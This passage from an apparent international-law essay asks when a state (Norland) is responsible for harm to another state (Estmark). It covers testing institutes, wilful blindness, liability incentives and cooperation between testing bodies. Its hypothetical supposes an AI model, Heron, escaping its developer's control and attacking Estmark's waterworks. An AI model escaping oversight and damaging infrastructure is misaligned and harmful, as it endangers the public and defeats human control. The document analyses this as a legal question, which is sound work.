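Norland may have trouble finding the right person to call in Estmark. Just Security argues that diplomatic channels for a rapid, coordinated response to AI harms do not exist unless the harm also falls into an older category such as cybercrime. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has a 24-hour contact network, but only for member countries and certain kinds of law enforcement. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* sees some convergence between American and Chinese rules on reporting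 incidents, but those rules mainly require companies to report to their own authorities and don't specify when those authorities must warn anyone abroad. The missing channel would explain a delay of an hour or two, but Norland could still telephone Estmark's embassy.

Estmark would have better evidence than at the previous stage. Its waterworks would have logs of the attack, and the company would have a timestamped copy of its report. The company would probably be happy to produce that copy, because it shows that the delay was the government's fault.

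If the company had hidden the escape, the proof would be in its own files and Norland would have had no actual knowledge. Estmark would then have to argue that a reasonable government would have required such reports, or would have noticed the attack by other means. The 1949 judgment might let Estmark rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, since it cannot search offices in Norland. But Estmark would still need something to connect what the company knew to what the government knew.

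Norland might also object that no person meant to attack anyone. But intention was not essential in 1949, since the Court held Albania responsible without finding out who laid the mines or why. The European Court of Human Rights has also applied the duty to protect life to mudslides, which nobody intends. In March 2026 Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued that lawyers should judge AI-enabled cyber operations by their foreseeable effects, because the intentions behind them may be impossible to reconstruct. He mentions Stuxnet, malware that was built for certain industrial systems but spread far beyond them. He was writing about systems that states use themselves, so his reasoning helps to show what was foreseeable, but it doesn't make Norland responsible for Heron as if Norland had launched it.

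The objection is more serious on one point, because the Corfu Channel duty refers to "acts" and a court might doubt that a program nobody directed had committed one. The no-harm rule avoids this problem for accidents, though it fits deliberate misuse less well. Estmark should therefore rely mainly on the no-harm rule if Heron escaped by itself, and on the Corfu Channel duty if somebody stole Heron and aimed it at the waterworks.

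### The government stops looking

If Norland closes its testing institute, or tells its staff to file the companies' reports without reading them, the effect depends on when it does so.

If Norland closes the institute before anyone has tested Heron, Estmark has no case under the narrow reading. The general warnings probably don't make Norland wilfully blind, since they gave it no reason to think that Heron in particular was dangerous. If Norland closes the institute after the bad test result, it still knows what the institute found. A minister who closes the institute to avoid hearing about Heron's next version is a good example of wilful blindness. But ministers may also close it to save money, or because independent auditors now do the work better, and Estmark would have to address those explanations.

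The closure is easy to prove from a budget or an official announcement. Norland's post room and the company would both have records of any reports that nobody read. However, Estmark cannot easily prove what the institute would have discovered.

Suppose a test would have had a 70 per cent chance of detecting the dangerous skill, and ministers would have had a 50 per cent chance of acting in time if it did. Testing would then have had only a 35 per cent chance of preventing the attack. If a court asked whether the closure had probably caused the harm, Estmark would lose, even though Norland had plainly failed to test for the skill.

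It therefore matters whether a failure to look is a wrong in itself. Coco and Dias say that a state breaches the Corfu Channel duty or the no-harm rule only after harm has occurred, so Estmark would have to wait for an attack before it could complain. They treat the duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment separately, as a duty to produce a result. Under the Human Rights Committee's approach, Norland could violate the right to life by ignoring a foreseeable threat that never materialised. The International Court of Justice has also found that a state broke its duty to assess a road project even though the project did little harm. These are better models for AI, because a ruling that Norland should have kept its institute open is of little use after a disaster.

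### Why testing can make a state more vulnerable

A government that tests AI models produces dated reports that name the models. After an accident, a claimant can use those reports to prove that the government knew of the danger. A government with no testing institute has no such reports, so its knowledge is harder to prove, as it is for a government that never inspects its chemical plants.

The problem is worse for AI than for chemical plants, because an institute can test many models in a year and find something worrying in most of them. The government might later have to explain each finding, even those about models that anyone can download and that it cannot recall. A legal adviser worried about this might prefer the testers to report orally rather than in writing.

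Companies face a similar incentive. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), summarised by The ALI Adviser, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits will discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He finds this especially worrying because society depends on them to discover those risks. He defends negligence as the basis for lawsuits, but thinks no change in liability law will solve this problem. He proposes regulation that empowers government bodies or neutral outside experts to investigate for themselves.

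Embarrassment at home is probably a more common reason than fear of liability for a government to avoid bad news about its AI companies. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so Estmark could seldom force either into court. Druzin and colleagues recommend human rights bodies partly because it may be hard to find a court with jurisdiction over other claims. But China has not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States does not accept individual complaints under it.

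Testing AI systems also creates less legal risk for a state than it might seem to. Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so knowing about a danger is not in itself a breach. A government that finds a dangerous capability, warns the people at risk and makes a reasonable attempt to have it fixed has a good defence even if an attack succeeds. It risks liability mainly when it finds a danger and does nothing. Courts could strengthen this defence by allowing governments a reasonable time to check a test result before they have to act on it.

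The simplest way to deal with a state that never looks is to treat the failure to look as the breach. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a developer of AI assistants is in breach if it could detect a pattern of harm among its users but does not, whatever it would have done with the information. The paper also anticipates that a developer could design its system so that nobody can detect such patterns, and then use privacy as an excuse. Norland did much the same when it closed its institute, though with less justification.

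The comparison is limited because the duty in that paper arises from the developer encouraging its users to rely on it, and Estmark never entrusted its safety to Norland in that way. A duty on Norland to find out needs a separate basis, such as the rules on assessing risks to other states. Both duties require only reasonable steps, so Norland would not have to test every chatbot.

Strict liability would deal with the incentive differently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of fault, as the law already does for some unusually dangerous activities. A company would then gain nothing by claiming ignorance and would have good reason to find dangers early. But a catastrophe could easily cost more than the company is worth. The bill also would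 not change the government's own incentive unless Norland had to pay what the company could not.

Tran looks at schemes that pool such losses, including compensation for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents, where the state sometimes covers damage above what private insurers will pay. If victims could claim from a common fund without proving what anyone knew, a government's test reports would be much less dangerous to it. But a government that pays the same share whether or not it tests has little financial reason to start. The fund could charge higher contributions to countries without a testing programme, but they might then refuse to join. Tran does not propose a specific design, and asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private industry's risks at all. Countries that regard AI as a race are unlikely to agree quickly on who should pay.

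Most governments could not test a model like Heron, because they lack the staff and the company is in another country. Oyarzábal has asked the International Law Commission to consider how cooperation could help states that cannot meet their due diligence obligations alone. For AI, the most practical form of cooperation would be an agreement between testing institutes to share findings about dangers to infrastructure in each other's countries, with a named contact in each country and a promise to keep technical details secret. Estmark could then repair its waterworks without having to prove what Norland knew.
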